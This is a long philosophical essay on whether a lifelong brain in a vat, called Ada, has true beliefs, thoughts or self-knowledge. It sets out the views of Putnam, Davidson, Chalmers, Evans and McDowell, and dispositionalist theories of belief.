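The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism and Self-Knowledge* describes a second form of the conflict between externalism and self-knowledge, alongside slow switching. In this form, externalists seem to let us know too much by reflection alone. Ted Warfield argued in 1998 that he could tell by reflection that he thinks that water is wet, that a brain in an otherwise empty world could not think this, and that he was therefore not such a brain. McKinsey answers with the example of Garrison, who thinks that Donald is clueless. On one common theory of names, nobody could have that thought unless Donald existed. If Garrison could know by reflection alone that he has the thought, he could also work out by reflection alone that Donald exists, which is absurd. McKinsey concludes that an externalist should allow this kind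 of self-knowledge only of narrow content.

Ada has never changed surroundings, so slow switching is not a problem for her. If Burge is right, she knows her own thoughts as well as we know ours. But she cannot know that the things she calls trees are program features, just as people in 1750 could not know that what they called water was H2O.

### Interpreting Ada

Davidson held that "belief is in its nature veridical", meaning that nobody could have mostly false beliefs, although any particular belief might be false. Pritchard (2013) reconstructs the argument in *Davidson and Radical Skepticism*. It begins with a problem about understanding strangers.

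Simonelli introduces Davidson with an example in which you are shipwrecked on an island and meet someone whose language is entirely foreign to you. A rabbit runs past and she says something. You could guess what her words meant if you knew what she believed, or tell what she believed if you knew what her words meant, but you know neither. Davidson calls the task of working out both *radical interpretation*, and he thinks that any sentence with a meaning must be interpretable in this way.

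You get into the circle by using the *principle of charity*, which is to assume that her beliefs are largely consistent and mostly true of the things around her. You then take her to have said something about the rabbit. Later evidence may make you revise the translation, but you couldn't have begun without the assumption.

Richard Rorty applied this method to a brain in a vat. An interpreter can translate the brain's sounds only by matching them with what the computer is feeding it. On Rorty's translation, sounds that seem to mean "It is Tuesday and I am eating tofu" actually mean something like "Now I am hooked up to sector 43762 of the hard drive". Ada's remark about the tree would be a true report of the same kind.

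A sceptic can accept all this as advice for interpreters and still ask whether anyone's beliefs are true. Charity makes a speaker's beliefs true by the interpreter's standards, but the two might share the same mistakes. Davidson at first replied by imagining an interpreter who knows everything about the world and about what causes the speaker to assent to each sentence. This interpreter would use the ordinary method and find the speaker mostly right. Since an omniscient interpreter makes no mistakes, the speaker would be mostly right.

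Few philosophers found the appeal to an omniscient interpreter convincing. We rely on charity because we don't know what is going on in a speaker's head, so an interpreter who already knew what would cause every utterance might not need it. Kirk Ludwig added that if we may imagine an omniscient interpreter, we may also imagine an "omnignorant" one, who is mostly wrong about the world. Communication requires much agreement, so if this interpreter could understand us, most of our beliefs would have to be false. We would need an independent reason to rule this interpreter out, and if we had one, we would not need the omniscient interpreter.

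Michael Williams raised an objection that applies to Ada. An omniscient interpreter would take her to be talking about events in the computer, but she does not understand herself to be doing so. Even if her beliefs were true under that interpretation, she would still be fundamentally mistaken about her situation.

There is a partial answer to Williams. If we could ask Ada whether the thing in front of her is part of a computer, she would say that it certainly isn't. But her word "computer" also refers to something in the machine, perhaps the program feature that gives her experiences of laptops, and the tree\* is not part of that. Her denial is therefore as true as her original remark. The answer is only partial because Ada also believes that trees grow from seeds, have rings and fall over in storms. Rorty's translation matches each sentence with a sector of the disk, but it doesn't ensure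 that the sectors are related to one another as Ada takes trees, seeds and storms to be related. To give an account that makes most of her beliefs true, we would have to find those relations in the machine, as Chalmers later tried to do.

By 1999 Davidson regretted introducing the omniscient interpreter. He said that it "does not advance my case" and that the case is better made without it. *On the Conceivability of an Omniscient Interpreter* (2009) defends the argument he gave up. It suggests that the problem came from making the omniscient interpreter use the same methods as a fallible human one, and that this can be fixed.

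### Two people and a common cause

Pritchard thinks that the omniscient interpreter was never essential, and that Davidson's view of how thoughts get their content matters more. Davidson called this process *triangulation*. Two creatures react to the same object and then to each other's reactions. If each drew a line from its own reaction back towards the cause, the lines would cross at the object they have in common, which is what their thoughts are about.

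This solves a problem for any causal account. When you see a tree, the causes of your thought include the tree, the light reflected from it and the impulses in your optic nerve. It takes two people's reactions to settle which of these the thought is about, because the two people share the tree but not the impulses.

Davidson's claim that we can't be mostly wrong follows from this. In the simplest cases, he says, a concept gets its content from being applied, so we don't first acquire it and then find out what it applies to. If people formed the concept of a tree by standing among trees and pointing at them, they couldn't have been wrong in all those cases. Davidson did not conclude that our beliefs therefore count as knowledge, since a belief can be true without being well enough justified.

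Sosa (2003), in *Davidson's Epistemology*, compares the argument with Kant's because it moves from the content of our minds to how the world must be. Even a sceptic has to admit to having thoughts, since doubting requires them. Barry Stroud objects that arguments of this type show only what we have to *believe*. Even if we can't help treating people's beliefs as mostly true, they may not be. Stroud also suspected that Davidson's conclusion was too strong, since it makes the truth of our beliefs as a whole less independent of our holding them than we suppose. Pritchard thinks that Davidson later had the more modest aim of offering a picture of belief on which the sceptical problem doesn't arise. On this reading, Davidson did not expect the picture to convert someone who already took the problem seriously.

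A more immediate difficulty for Ada is that she is alone, so nobody else reacts to what she reacts to. If triangulation is necessary for thought, she seems to have no thoughts for an interpreter to find true. In the version of Putnam's story that Wright quotes, by contrast, a vat full of brains shares one collective hallucination, and when one brain seems to speak, another really does seem to hear the words. Those brains could triangulate on a common cause in the machine. On Davidson's mature view, then, whether Ada has mostly true beliefs or none may depend on whether the vat contains a second brain.

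One can also accept that belief is tied to interpretation without accepting charity. Richard Grandy proposed that an interpreter should aim to make a speaker intelligible, which does not always mean making her right. An onlooker who followed this principle might say that Ada believes there is a tree in front of her, because anyone would believe this after a life like hers. Davidson would answer that the onlooker is attributing his own concepts to her.

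### Trees made of bits

Chalmers thinks Putnam and Davidson were right about Ada, but that their externalism doesn't support that conclusion well enough. Besides the problem about phlogiston, he points out that Twin Earth stories work for some words and not others. It is easy to imagine inner duplicates who use "water" or "tree" for different things, but much harder to imagine this for "three", "object" or "philosopher". So Putnam's reasoning doesn't show that Ada is right when she says "I can see three objects". If that statement is false, it is hard to see how "I can see an apple, a banana and an orange" could be true.

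In *The Matrix as Metaphysics*, Chalmers therefore discusses what the world is like before he discusses what words mean. He asks the reader to consider three hypotheses that we cannot conclusively rule out.

1. Beneath the level of quarks and electrons there is a level of computation, and physical processes consist of computational ones.
2. Beings outside physical space and time created physical space and time and everything in them.
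3. Our minds are outside physical space and have always been there, but they receive inputs from physical processes and send outputs back.

Some physicists take the first seriously, many religious people accept something like the second, and Descartes accepted something like the third. If any or all of them turned out to be true, we would have learned something surprising about what underlies tables and hands, but we wouldn't conclude that there were no tables or hands.

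Chalmers then argues that the three hypotheses together, with the added detail that the creators designed the computation to simulate a world, amount to the hypothesis that one has always been in a vat. Both describe a mind interacting with a computation that someone outside set up. A person who comes to accept that they have always been in a vat should conclude that trees consist of bits, and keep believing in trees.

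Ada's case differs from this in one respect, because her machinery arose by chance, but that shouldn't matter much. Chalmers holds that if a computation could underlie physical reality, neither its origin nor its purpose affects whether it does. It only needs enough detail to match the physical processes and the right connection to the thinker's experiences. He gives the same answer to people who say that a simulation is never the real thing. He agrees that a simulation running in an isolated computer, connected to nobody's experiences, is merely a simulation.

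Ada believes she is out in the sun, and Chalmers argues that she isn't necessarily in the dark just because her brain is. He imagines that Descartes was right that minds are outside physical space, and that they are made of ectoplasm. While you sit in the garden, an angel inspects your ectoplasm and sees that no sunlight is falling on it. The angel would be wrong to conclude that you are mistaken about being in the sun, because your belief is about your body and the garden, and your mind interacts with both.

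How we should describe Ada's situation also depends on whether we are in a simulation. If we are not, a virtual tree is not a tree, and it would be false for *us* to say that there is a tree in front of her. Her own sentence is still true because her word "tree" refers to virtual trees. If we are in a simulation, our trees have always been virtual too.

How much Ada gets right depends on how much the computer models. If it simulates only the park and adds other places when she travels to them, she is right about the oak and wrong about most of what she believes about distant countries. Chalmers compares this with Truman's situation and concludes that a person in a full simulation is better off than Truman, who is badly mistaken about everything beyond Sea Haven. But Chalmers accepts that a person whose experiences had no cause, and were orderly only by coincidence, would be wrong about nearly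 everything.

### The structure of Ada's world

The argument so far relies on our reactions to imagined discoveries. In *Structuralism as a Response to Skepticism*, Chalmers tries to explain why those reactions are correct. He argues that our concepts of physical things are concepts of whatever plays a certain role.

Take mass. We know mass as the property that makes things hard to accelerate, that subjects them to gravity and that makes them feel heavy. Call all this "the mass role". Chalmers proposes that "mass" just means "the property that plays the mass role". He does the same for distance and for other physical terms, following a method that goes back to the philosopher Frank Ramsey. Consider the sentence "There is an object with a mass of two kilograms three metres from me." With *R*₁ standing for the mass role and *R*₂ for the distance role, it becomes:

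∃x ∃φ ∃ψ ( *R*₁(φ) & *R*₂(ψ) & φ(x) = 2 & ψ(x, me) = 3 )

In words, there is an object x, a property φ that plays the mass role and a relation ψ that plays the distance role. The object x has the value 2 for φ and is related to me by ψ with the value 3. The sentence itself no longer contains the words "mass" and "distance". The mathematician Max Newman pointed out in 1928 that if the roles used only logical and mathematical terms, the sentence would have almost no content, since any world with enough objects could satisfy it. Chalmers therefore includes causes, laws of nature and experiences in the roles.

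The argument about the vat then has two premises.

1. Every claim about the physical world is equivalent to a claim about structure of this kind.
2. If a positive claim about structure is true in an ordinary world, it is also true in a complete simulation of that world.
3. So if a positive physical claim is true in the ordinary world, it is true in the simulation.

"Positive" excludes claims such as "there is nothing outside the universe", which a simulation could easily make false. The second premise is plausible because a good simulation copies causes as well as appearances. If a branch would break under a child's weight, then some data structure in the machine has a value that represents the weight and helps cause a change in the data structure that represents the branch. Rorty's translation left out these causal relations. They also give a reason, which the causal constraint could not,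 to think that Ada's word refers to the program feature. The tree\* plays nearly the whole role of a tree, unlike phlogiston, which failed because nothing played the role that chemists had given it.

Chalmers argues that different properties can play the mass role in different places. In Ada's surroundings a computational property plays it, and her word "mass" refers to that property. This is his reply to a possible objection, that the Empire State Building has a mass of 331 million kilograms while a computer simulating it could weigh very little. It also doesn't matter that the computational property depends on underlying electronics, or that someone could switch the machine off. If we discovered that mass in our own world depends on something deeper, or that a god keeps the laws of nature going from moment to moment, we would not say that nothing had any mass.

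The first premise is most open to attack when applied to space. Many people feel they know what it is for a tree to be in front of them, and that this is more than knowing that something plays a certain role in how things move and interact and in what they experience. In the machine, there may be nothing in front of anything in that sense. Jonathan Vogel has argued against both the structuralist account of space and the reply to scepticism that rests on it.

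Chalmers grants that we may have a concept of this richer space, but he doubts that our world contains it. Relativity makes lengths depend on a frame of reference, and on some current theories space is not a basic feature of the world. We accept these theories and still say that people are six feet tall. If our everyday beliefs required the richer space, they would be false too, and Ada would be no worse off than we are. This is a good reply to someone who thinks that ordinary beliefs about location remain true under modern physics *because* they were only ever about the role. It will not satisfy someone who thinks that physical space, however strange, still shares something with space as we experience it that a data structure lacks.

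### Words that reach outside the simulation

Chalmers thinks that only some of Ada's words, such as "hair" and "Tucson", change their reference. He calls words such as "friend", "action" and "philosopher" *semantically neutral* because they mean the same in the vat as outside it. Someone can be a philosopher, for example, whatever she is made of. In *Skepticism revisited*, Hanley (2016) accepts that virtual objects exist but argues that the neutral words bring the sceptical problem back.

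Suppose a brain in a vat in Tucson experiences life in a rainy village and thinks, "I am not in a desert city." A name such as "Tucson" refers only to the place to which the speaker has the right causal link, so the brain can't think about Tucson. But words for kinds apply to every instance of the kind, including those the speaker has never come across. If "desert" and "city" are as neutral as "friend" seems to be, the brain's phrase "desert city" applies to Tucson, where the brain is. Its belief then seems true of the simulated world and false of the world that contains the vat. Hanley calls this predicament *semantic strangeness* and thinks its mere possibility threatens knowledge.

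Chalmers could reply about the desert city as he did about the dark room, by saying that the brain is in Tucson and the person is not. That reply doesn't work for the word "envatted", which he treats as neutral and defines as having a cognitive system that exchanges inputs and outputs with a simulation. Ada has such a system, so if she thinks "I am not envatted", she is wrong. Chalmers accepts this. He regards Putnam's proof as a red herring because a person who can't think "I am a brain in a vat" could still have the true thought "I am envatted."

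Another reply is that hardly any words are neutral, because even a city must be made of the right basic stuff. A city in a simulation would then be a city\*, and the brain's phrase would not apply to Tucson. Hanley answers that the world outside the vat might also be made of bits, as part of a larger simulation. Both worlds would then be made of the same stuff, and the strangeness would return. We can't tell whether we are in such a situation.

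Little of this affects Ada's beliefs about deserts and cities, because there are no deserts or cities outside her vat. The neutral words matter to her in a different way, because she believes that she has a husband and friends. Chalmers says that an envatted person's belief that she has friends is correct if her friends have vats of their own, or if the right kind of computation is enough for consciousness. Ada's world contains no other brains, so if computation alone does not produce minds, she is right about the trees and the weather but wrong to believe that anyone has ever loved her. Most of her beliefs might still be true, but these are the errors that we find most disturbing in Truman's case.

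### Where the three accounts part

Changing Ada's case makes the disagreements over it clearer. Suppose first that we put a second brain in the vat and connect it to the same program. For Davidson, this could determine whether Ada has thoughts at all. Putnam and Chalmers have no reason to change what they say about her word "tree", although Chalmers would now allow that she might have a friend, since the second brain could be one.

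Suppose instead that the computer contains no model of a park and simply plays a fixed series of signals that happens to fit everything Ada tries to do. Some stretches of the series would still regularly cause tree experiences, and a simple causal account might count those stretches as what her word "tree" refers to. But on Chalmers's account, her beliefs are true because the machine contains things that affect one another as trees, branches and storms do, and it is doubtful that a fixed series of signals contains such things.

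They also disagree about how far Ada's beliefs differ from ours. Putnam says they differ in reference, and he says little about what she might share with us. In Rorty's version of Davidson, her beliefs are about sectors of a hard drive and are nothing like our beliefs about trees. Chalmers thinks Ada and an ordinary walker both correctly believe that something in front of them plays the tree role. On his view, her belief differs from ours in its broad content, but the two also share some content, much as the internalist said.

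Ben's belief about the tree is false on all three accounts, at least this morning. Putnam's constraint links his word "tree" to the trees he grew up with. On Davidson's account, Ben's past conversations about trees with other people have already settled what his concept applies to, and one morning of deception leaves most of his beliefs true. Chalmers gives the example of a man who is connected to a simulation overnight and seems to fly to Las Vegas and gamble there. The man thinks he is in Las Vegas, by which he means the city he has heard about all his life, but he is in a laboratory.

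Chalmers also describes the reverse of Ben's case, in which a person came into existence last night, complete with memories, in a simulation that also began last night. She would be mostly right about her current surroundings but mostly wrong about her past.

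## No belief about an outside world

If Davidson is right that thought requires a second person, then Ada, alone in her vat, might have no thoughts at all. In that case she is wrong about her own mind as well as about the park, because it seems to her that she believes something about a tree when she doesn't. Gareth Evans, in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), and John McDowell, in "Singular Thought and the Extent of Inner Space" (1986), argued that such mistakes about one's own mind are possible by considering how we think about particular things.

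### Thoughts that need their objects

Philosophers call a thought *singular* when it is about a particular object, as when someone looks at a tree and thinks "That tree is tall." The thought "The tallest tree in the park is an oak" is not singular, because it is about whichever tree fits the description, and the thinker need not have seen that tree. Evans and McDowell hold that singular thoughts are *object-dependent*, meaning that nobody could have such a thought if its object did not exist.

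In *Thought Without Illusion*, Aasen traces the idea to Bertrand Russell, who held that the object itself is part of the thought. Evans and McDowell replaced the object with a way of thinking of it that is available only if the object exists. This lets them say that a person can think of one tree in two ways without realising it is the same tree.

Suppose that last spring, when Ben still had a body, a fever made him hallucinate an elm on an empty lawn, and he thought, "That tree is tall." Had the elm been real, its height would have settled whether he was right. But the lawn was empty, and the heights of trees elsewhere have no bearing on whether he was right. Evans and McDowell conclude that his words express no complete thought, rather than a false one. They sometimes call what he had a "mock thought", but Aasen stresses that a mock thought is not a kind of thought.

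Evans allows that images, words and "various ancillary thoughts" may pass through Ben's mind. Ben can still have the general thought that there is an elm on the lawn, which is false. He lacks only the thought he would try to express by pointing. The internalist is therefore wrong to claim that Ben shares that thought with a man looking at a real elm. *Singular Thought and Cartesian Philosophy* (2010) draws the same consequence from the case of a man who seems to see his cat Marco while on LSD. His words "This cat is black" express no thought about Marco, and this occasion shares no content with one on which he really sees the cat.

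Arthur Prior had objected to this idea. To be wrong in this way, Ben must apparently think "I am thinking that that tree is tall", and he can't think that unless he can think that that tree is tall. Evans agreed that the longer thought requires the shorter one but denied that Ben needs to have the longer one. On Aasen's reading, Ben's illusion is only that he can't tell his situation from one in which he does think that that tree is tall. Burge's self-verifying judgements don't protect Ben from this illusion either, because on the empty lawn he can't make one.

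Ott (2004), in a *Book Review* of McDowell's collected papers, finds it disconcerting that we could be mistaken about whether we are having a thought. McDowell answers that people do have special authority, but only over how things seem to them. Macdonald (2006), in *Self-Knowledge and Inner Space*, explains that for McDowell, when it seems to Ben that there is an elm on the lawn, either an elm is plainly there or there merely seems to be one. Ben can be certain that it seems so, but a friend who sees the bare lawn knows better than he does which of the two it is. Macdonald thinks McDowell still has to explain why people are usually better placed than others to know what they are thinking.

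McDowell accepts these consequences because he thinks the alternative is worse. If our inner lives would be the same with no world around us, he argues, it is hard to see why experience is not "blank or blind", or how it could even seem to reveal a world. Ott finds too little support for this claim and suspects that it begs the question against the sceptic, who assumes that thoughts have their content whatever exists outside. Horgan and Tienson, who derive content from what experience is like, would also reject it.

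### What Ada would lose

Ada's remark "There is a tree in front of me" is general, so object-dependence alone doesn't rule out the belief it expresses. But she would lose every thought of the form "that tree is tall" or "this bench is wet". McDowell includes thoughts that we express with proper names, so she would also lose her thoughts about her husband and her home town. She would have few everyday thoughts left, since most of what people plan and worry about concerns particular people and things.

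Ada's general thoughts about trees are at risk for a different reason. Macdonald compares two women. One lives in a world with tigers and on one occasion tries to think about a tiger that isn't there. She fails to have that thought but can think about tigers at other times. The other lives in a world that has never contained tigers, so she can't have tiger thoughts at all. Ben on the lawn is like the first woman, and Ada is like the second.

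The second woman's world contains "pligers", which look and behave like tigers, and an externalist would normally say that she thinks about those. Ada's machine may likewise give her trees\* to think about. Evans held that someone thinking about a particular thing must know which thing it is, meaning she can tell it apart from everything else. Ada can arguably do this, since she can keep track of "that tree" all afternoon and pick it out from its neighbours. So the claim that she has no thoughts about anything outside her needs the further premise that her contact with the machine is the wrong kind to give her objects to think about. Evans and McDowell's account of the hallucinated elm doesn't supply this premise, because in that case there was nothing in place of the elm to think about.

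If the premise is true, Ada would keep her beliefs about arithmetic and perhaps her thoughts about her own pains and about how things look to her. She might lose even her thoughts about herself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Self-Consciousness*, Evans held that "I"-thoughts can fail to refer, for example if a person's introspection informed her about one person and her bodily experience came from another. Ada's bodily experience comes from a computer rather than a second person, so it is not clear that her "I" fails to refer. But on Evans's view, seeming to think about herself doesn't guarantee that she is doing so.

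### The man who seems to understand Japanese

Someone whose words meant nothing might not notice, though it is natural to think they would. A case of Putnam's suggests this. A man who knows no Japanese is hypnotized into feeling that he understands it. Japanese sentences run through his mind, and he feels he knows what each one means. But he can't use them. If someone asked him in Japanese to shut the door, he wouldn't know what to do, and he couldn't say which of two sentences followed from the other.

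The man does not understand Japanese, although he may be unable to tell this from his stream of consciousness. Putnam concluded that understanding is an ability to use sentences in the right circumstances, rather than a feeling that accompanies them. Ada's conviction that she knows what she means by "tree" is therefore weak evidence that she means anything by it.

However, the case doesn't show that Ada is in the same position. A Japanese speaker could expose the hypnotised man within a minute, whereas Ada passes every test anyone in her apparent world could set. She can tell an oak from a birch, infers that a felled tree will no longer give shade, and does what people seem to ask of her. If understanding consisted only of such abilities, she would understand her words as well as Ben does. To deny that she does, Putnam also needs the causal constraint.

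### Orderly deception and noise

Davidson's account of content implies that the deceiver's method matters a great deal. In a passage that Pritchard quotes, Davidson says that if anything systematically causes certain experiences, then that is what the person's thoughts are about. If nothing does, "there is no content to be mistaken about".

Ada's program causes her tree experiences in an orderly way, so she meets this condition, even if she lacks the companion whom Davidson also requires. Suppose instead that loose wiring had fed her brain since birth. She would probably experience a chaos of flashes and noises and could form no expectations, and few people would credit her with beliefs about trees. The case is more revealing if, by extraordinary luck, the loose wiring gave her exactly the experiences she has now. A spark would cause one tree experience and a bubble in the fluid would cause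 the next, with nothing in common between the causes.

An internalist will say that this unlucky Ada shares Ben's beliefs and that they are false, and Chalmers also thinks she is wrong about nearly everything. On Davidson's view, she has no beliefs about an outside world that could be wrong. Chalmers can allow her the concept of whatever plays the tree role even if nothing plays it. For Davidson, a concept gets its content from being applied, so she can't have one without some regular cause to apply it to.

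Noise that began only last night would not have this effect on Ben, because his words already have their content. On Davidson's view, then, a deceiver who wants his victim to have mostly false beliefs about trees has to begin with someone who has already met trees. If he is erratic from the start, she will have no beliefs about trees, and if he is orderly from the start, her beliefs will be true of whatever he uses to deceive her. Davidson's remark doesn't specify how regular the causes must be, but an occasional spark in an otherwise orderly machine should not prevent the victim from having beliefs, since people who sometimes hallucinate can still think about trees.

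### Swampman

Davidson gave history the same importance in a 1987 story. Millikan quotes it in *On Swampkinds* (2014). Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while Davidson stands nearby. It reduces his body to its elements and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical replica of him, made of different molecules. The replica, Swampman, moves into Davidson's house and seems to write articles on radical interpretation, and nobody can tell the difference.

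Davidson insists that he and his replica, Swampman, differ. Swampman can't recognise Davidson's friends, because it has never met them, and to recognise someone is to know them *again*. Davidson goes further and says he doesn't see how Swampman can mean anything by its sounds or have any thoughts.

Unlike Ada, who has a lifetime of orderly causes behind her but no trees, Swampman is surrounded by trees but has no past. The signals reaching his brain on his first morning are accurate. If he steps round a birch and says "That's a birch", it is hard to say what he has got wrong, and many people will feel that he believes what he says. Davidson has to say that Swampman's sentence has no meaning, even though Davidson would have said something true by making the same sounds a minute earlier.

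This verdict is also hard to reconcile with Davidson's own method. Lepore and Ludwig, in *Davidson*, explain that his radical interpreter may use only evidence available to an observer. An interpreter who met Swampman in the street would readily interpret him as a rational speaker with mostly true beliefs about his surroundings. Davidson can reply that the interpreter has missed some relevant evidence, since an observer at the swamp could have seen the lightning. But then a good interpretation must fit the speaker's past as well as what he says and does now.

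The denial is more plausible for some of Swampman's apparent beliefs than for others. When he seems to remember a particular student, nothing links him to her, and Evans and McDowell would have a similar reason to say that he has no thought about her. His remark about the birch in front of him is different, because he can see it. If thoughts about birches also require a history with them, he could presumably acquire those thoughts by living among birches and talking to people about them, much as what Ben's words refer to slowly changes in the vat.

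### Acting on a thought that isn't there

People who have lost their thoughts in these ways still seem to act for reasons. Harold Noonan, Gabriel Segal and others used this to object to object-dependent thoughts. Crawford sets out and answers their objection in *In Defence of Object-Dependent Thoughts*. Ralph comes in from mowing the lawn on a hot day, sees a glass of lemonade on the kitchen counter and reaches for it. His duplicate, Twin Ralph, reaches out in the same way, but he is hallucinating the glass.

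1. Twin Ralph acts rationally, so some set of his beliefs and desires explains why he reaches out.
2. He has no object-dependent thoughts about a glass, since there isn't one, so this set contains none.
3. Ralph is his duplicate and has all the same beliefs and desires, so the set explains Ralph's reaching too.
4. Object-dependent thoughts are therefore unnecessary for explaining what people do.

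Crawford replies that Ralph picks up a particular glass and Twin Ralph does not. Noonan's side can explain this by adding that there happens to be a glass where Ralph reaches. To show that this isn't enough, Crawford introduces Lucky Ralph, who hallucinates a glass exactly where there is a real one he doesn't see. His hand closes on the real glass. Lucky Ralph has the same beliefs that Ralph and Twin Ralph share, and there is a glass where he reaches, but only Ralph picks up the glass intentionally.

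Noonan suggested that the two differ in knowledge, since Ralph knows that there is a glass in front of him, while Lucky Ralph is right by accident. Crawford answers that even if the unseen glass somehow caused the hallucination, so that Lucky Ralph was no longer right by accident, he still wouldn't have intended to pick up *that* glass. Crawford adds that if a gin and tonic stands beside the lemonade, we can't predict which glass Ralph will reach for just from knowing that he wants "that glass of lemonade". We also need to know which glass he takes it to be.

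This is a good defence of object-dependent thoughts in people who deal with real objects. It is much weaker in Ada's case, because everything she does is like Twin Ralph's reaching. Crawford leaves open whether a pure hallucinator acts rationally, but a defender of the view must eventually answer that question about Ada. She seems to step round the tree because she believes it is in her way, and the absence of a belief can't explain why she does so.

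One reply is that it *seems* to her that she has the belief, and that this is enough to make her step aside. Aasen asks what produces the seeming. When a person has a singular thought, having it explains why she seems to have it, but that can't be the explanation when the thought is missing. The hallucination alone isn't enough either, since someone can hallucinate an apple without seeming to have a singular thought about it. Aasen prefers to say that the hallucinator does have a singular thought, about an object that exists partly because her mind is directed at it. Byrne and Manzotti, in *Hallucination and Its Objects*, explain why this view is tempting but hard to defend. There is considerable pressure to say that a person who hallucinates a flying pig is aware of *something*, but philosophers have found it almost impossible to come up with a plausible candidate.

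Another reply is to appeal to general and descriptive thoughts. If Ben had walked round the hallucinated elm, we could explain this by saying he believed there was a tree on the lawn and didn't want to bump into it. Evans, in a passage that Chrisley discusses in *Singular Terms and Reference*, introduces the name "Julius" for whoever invented the zip. A sentence containing "Julius" can express a thought even if nobody invented the zip, because the description gives the name its meaning. A hallucinator could think in the same way about whatever tree is standing where he seems to see one. Crawford points out, however, that Noonan and Segal themselves accept that descriptions can't always replace "that". For example, a thirsty man who believes only that there is a glass somewhere in front of him doesn't know where to reach.

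The retreat is harder for Ada, because if the causal constraint holds and nothing in the machine takes the place of trees, she has no concept of a tree to use in a description. She would have to use a description like "whatever regularly gives me experiences of this kind". If she can think that, she has a belief about an outside world in both vats. Her belief that there is such a thing is true in the orderly vat and false in the one with loose wiring. Davidson could reply that "regularly" and "gives" also depend on a shared world for their content. He would then have to explain how Ada came to step round the tree without mentioning any of her beliefs, as we explain a blink, even though it seems to her that she has been planning this walk since yesterday.

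## Belief as a pattern of dispositions, and where sincere avowal parts from it

*Dispositionalists* hold that Ada's belief consists in her readiness to step round the tree, together with similar tendencies to infer and feel. They therefore don't have to explain how she could step round it without a belief. If someone has manufactured her evidence, this may make her belief false or affect what it is about, but she still has a belief.

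The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on belief illustrates the dispositional view with Rudolfo, an alien who arrives on Earth and becomes a tax lawyer, a football fan and a Democratic Party activist. We know almost nothing about what goes on in his head, yet it seems natural to say he believes that a field goal is worth three points. Representationalists, who are probably the majority among philosophers of mind, hold that a believer must also have an inner representation of the fact that plays the right part in her thinking. Dispositionalists answer that inner representations matter only so far as they produce the pattern of behaviour.

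### What counts as acting for Ada

Robert Stalnaker gave a version of the view in 1984, which Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini quote in *AI Wellbeing* (2025). According to Stalnaker, a person believes that P if she is disposed to act in ways that would tend to get her what she wants if P and her other beliefs were true. Similarly, she wants something if she is disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if her beliefs were true.

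The woman walks past the shop because she believes there is milk at home. She satisfies the formula even if her son has finished the bottle, since walking past would get her the tea she wants if she were right. The formula therefore allows false beliefs and sets no limit on how many a person can have.

Stalnaker defines belief and desire together because of an objection Roderick Chisholm raised in 1957, that no belief has a characteristic behaviour of its own. Someone who believes it will rain takes an umbrella only if she wants to stay dry and thinks umbrellas keep water off. An observer therefore has to work out a person's beliefs and desires at the same time.

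Ada satisfies the formula for believing that there is a tree in front of her. Her brain's signals wouldn't take her round a real tree in front of her vat, because she has no legs. But the formula also requires us to suppose that her other beliefs are true, and she believes that she has legs. If she had legs and there were a tree in her path, the same signals would take her round it to the bench where she wants to sit.

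She also satisfies it for a different belief. Suppose she wants to reach the bench\*, the part of the program that gives her bench experiences. Her signals achieve this if there is a tree\* in front\* of her. We can credit her with a false belief about a tree and a desire about a bench, or with a true belief about a tree\* and a desire about a bench\*. Both pairs predict the same signals. To choose between them, a dispositionalist must borrow a theory of content from Putnam, Chalmers or the internalists.

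One might also deny that sending signals counts as acting. This resembles an old objection to dispositionalism, that a newly paralysed person still has many beliefs she can't act on. Galen Strawson imagined a more extreme case, a species of "weather watchers" who have beliefs and desires about the weather but are built so that they can never act on them.

Schwitzgebel (2000), in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, deals with such cases by widening the range of relevant dispositions. He compares believing something with being hot-tempered. A hot-tempered man flares up at small provocations and takes a long time to calm down after a quarrel, and being hot-tempered is nothing more than fitting this profile well enough. The belief that there is beer in the fridge has a profile too, which contains three kinds of disposition:

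- behavioural ones, such as looking in the fridge when one wants a beer, or offering one to a thirsty guest;
- felt ones, which Schwitzgebel calls phenomenal, such as feeling surprise if the beer has gone;
- cognitive ones, such as concluding that there is something in the fridge.

No single disposition is necessary or sufficient for belief. The more of them a person has, and the more central they are to the profile, the more appropriate it is to say that she has the belief. She may also have an excuse for not showing one. If Joe doesn't offer his guest a beer because he is stingy, or because his voice would set off a bomb, that isn't evidence that he doesn't know about the beer. Physical incapacity is one of the clearest excuses. The weather watchers can't act, but they can feel surprised by a storm and draw conclusions from a dark sky, so Schwitzgebel counts them as believers.

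On this account, Ada easily counts as having beliefs. She is excused from walking and pointing because she has no body, and she has the rest of the profile. She arguably has the bodily dispositions too, just as a paralysed woman may still be disposed to fetch her umbrella, since she would do so if she recovered. If a surgeon connected Ada's brain to a healthy body and put her in a real park, she would immediately walk round the trees. This won't persuade an externalist, who can point out that Twin Oscar would drink our water if he came to Earth, even though all his beliefs had been about XYZ.

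On Schwitzgebel's account, whether Ada and Ben believe the same thing depends on why we are asking. Some dispositions involve a person's history. Ben is disposed to take the thing in front of him for the same kind of thing he climbed as a boy, and Ada has never climbed anything of that kind. Whether such differences matter depends on the purpose of the question. Schwitzgebel imagines two water engineers, one from Earth and one from Twin Earth, who suddenly change places. If colleagues worry that the newcomer can't carry on the project, it seems right to reassure them that he has the same opinions about treating water as the engineer he replaced. Similarly, a surgeon who needs to know whether Ada and Ben will walk into trees can say that they share a belief, but someone who wants to know which of them is wrong this morning may need to distinguish their beliefs.

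It may seem odd that Ada's beliefs depend on the interests of the person describing her. Schwitzgebel reasonably replies that her state stays the same and only the best description of it changes. But if the truth of her belief depends on its content, and its content depends on the purpose of the description, then the question of whether Ada is mistaken has no answer until someone specifies a purpose.

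His account also differs from ordinary *functionalism*, the view that a mental state is defined by its typical causes as well as its effects. For example, seeing a red shirt in daylight typically causes the belief that it is red. Ada has never seen anything, so a functionalist must decide whether the computer's signals can count as the right type of cause. Schwitzgebel requires only dispositions concerning what the person will do, think and feel. On his view, Swampman, Davidson's accidental replica, can believe on his first morning that there is a birch in front of him, even though he lacks the dispositions that depend on having a past.

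### Predicting Ada

Daniel Dennett, the best-known interpretivist besides Davidson, approaches belief through prediction. We can use the laws of physics to predict a diver's path through the air, and what we know about the function of the heart to predict that a jogger's pulse will rise on a hill. Neither method helps much in explaining why Heddy is boarding up her windows and buying tinned food, or in predicting what she will do next. We do much better if we assume that she believes a hurricane may be coming and wants to be safe. Dennett calls this third method taking the *intentional stance*, and he holds that anything whose behaviour we can predict well this way is a believer in the fullest sense.

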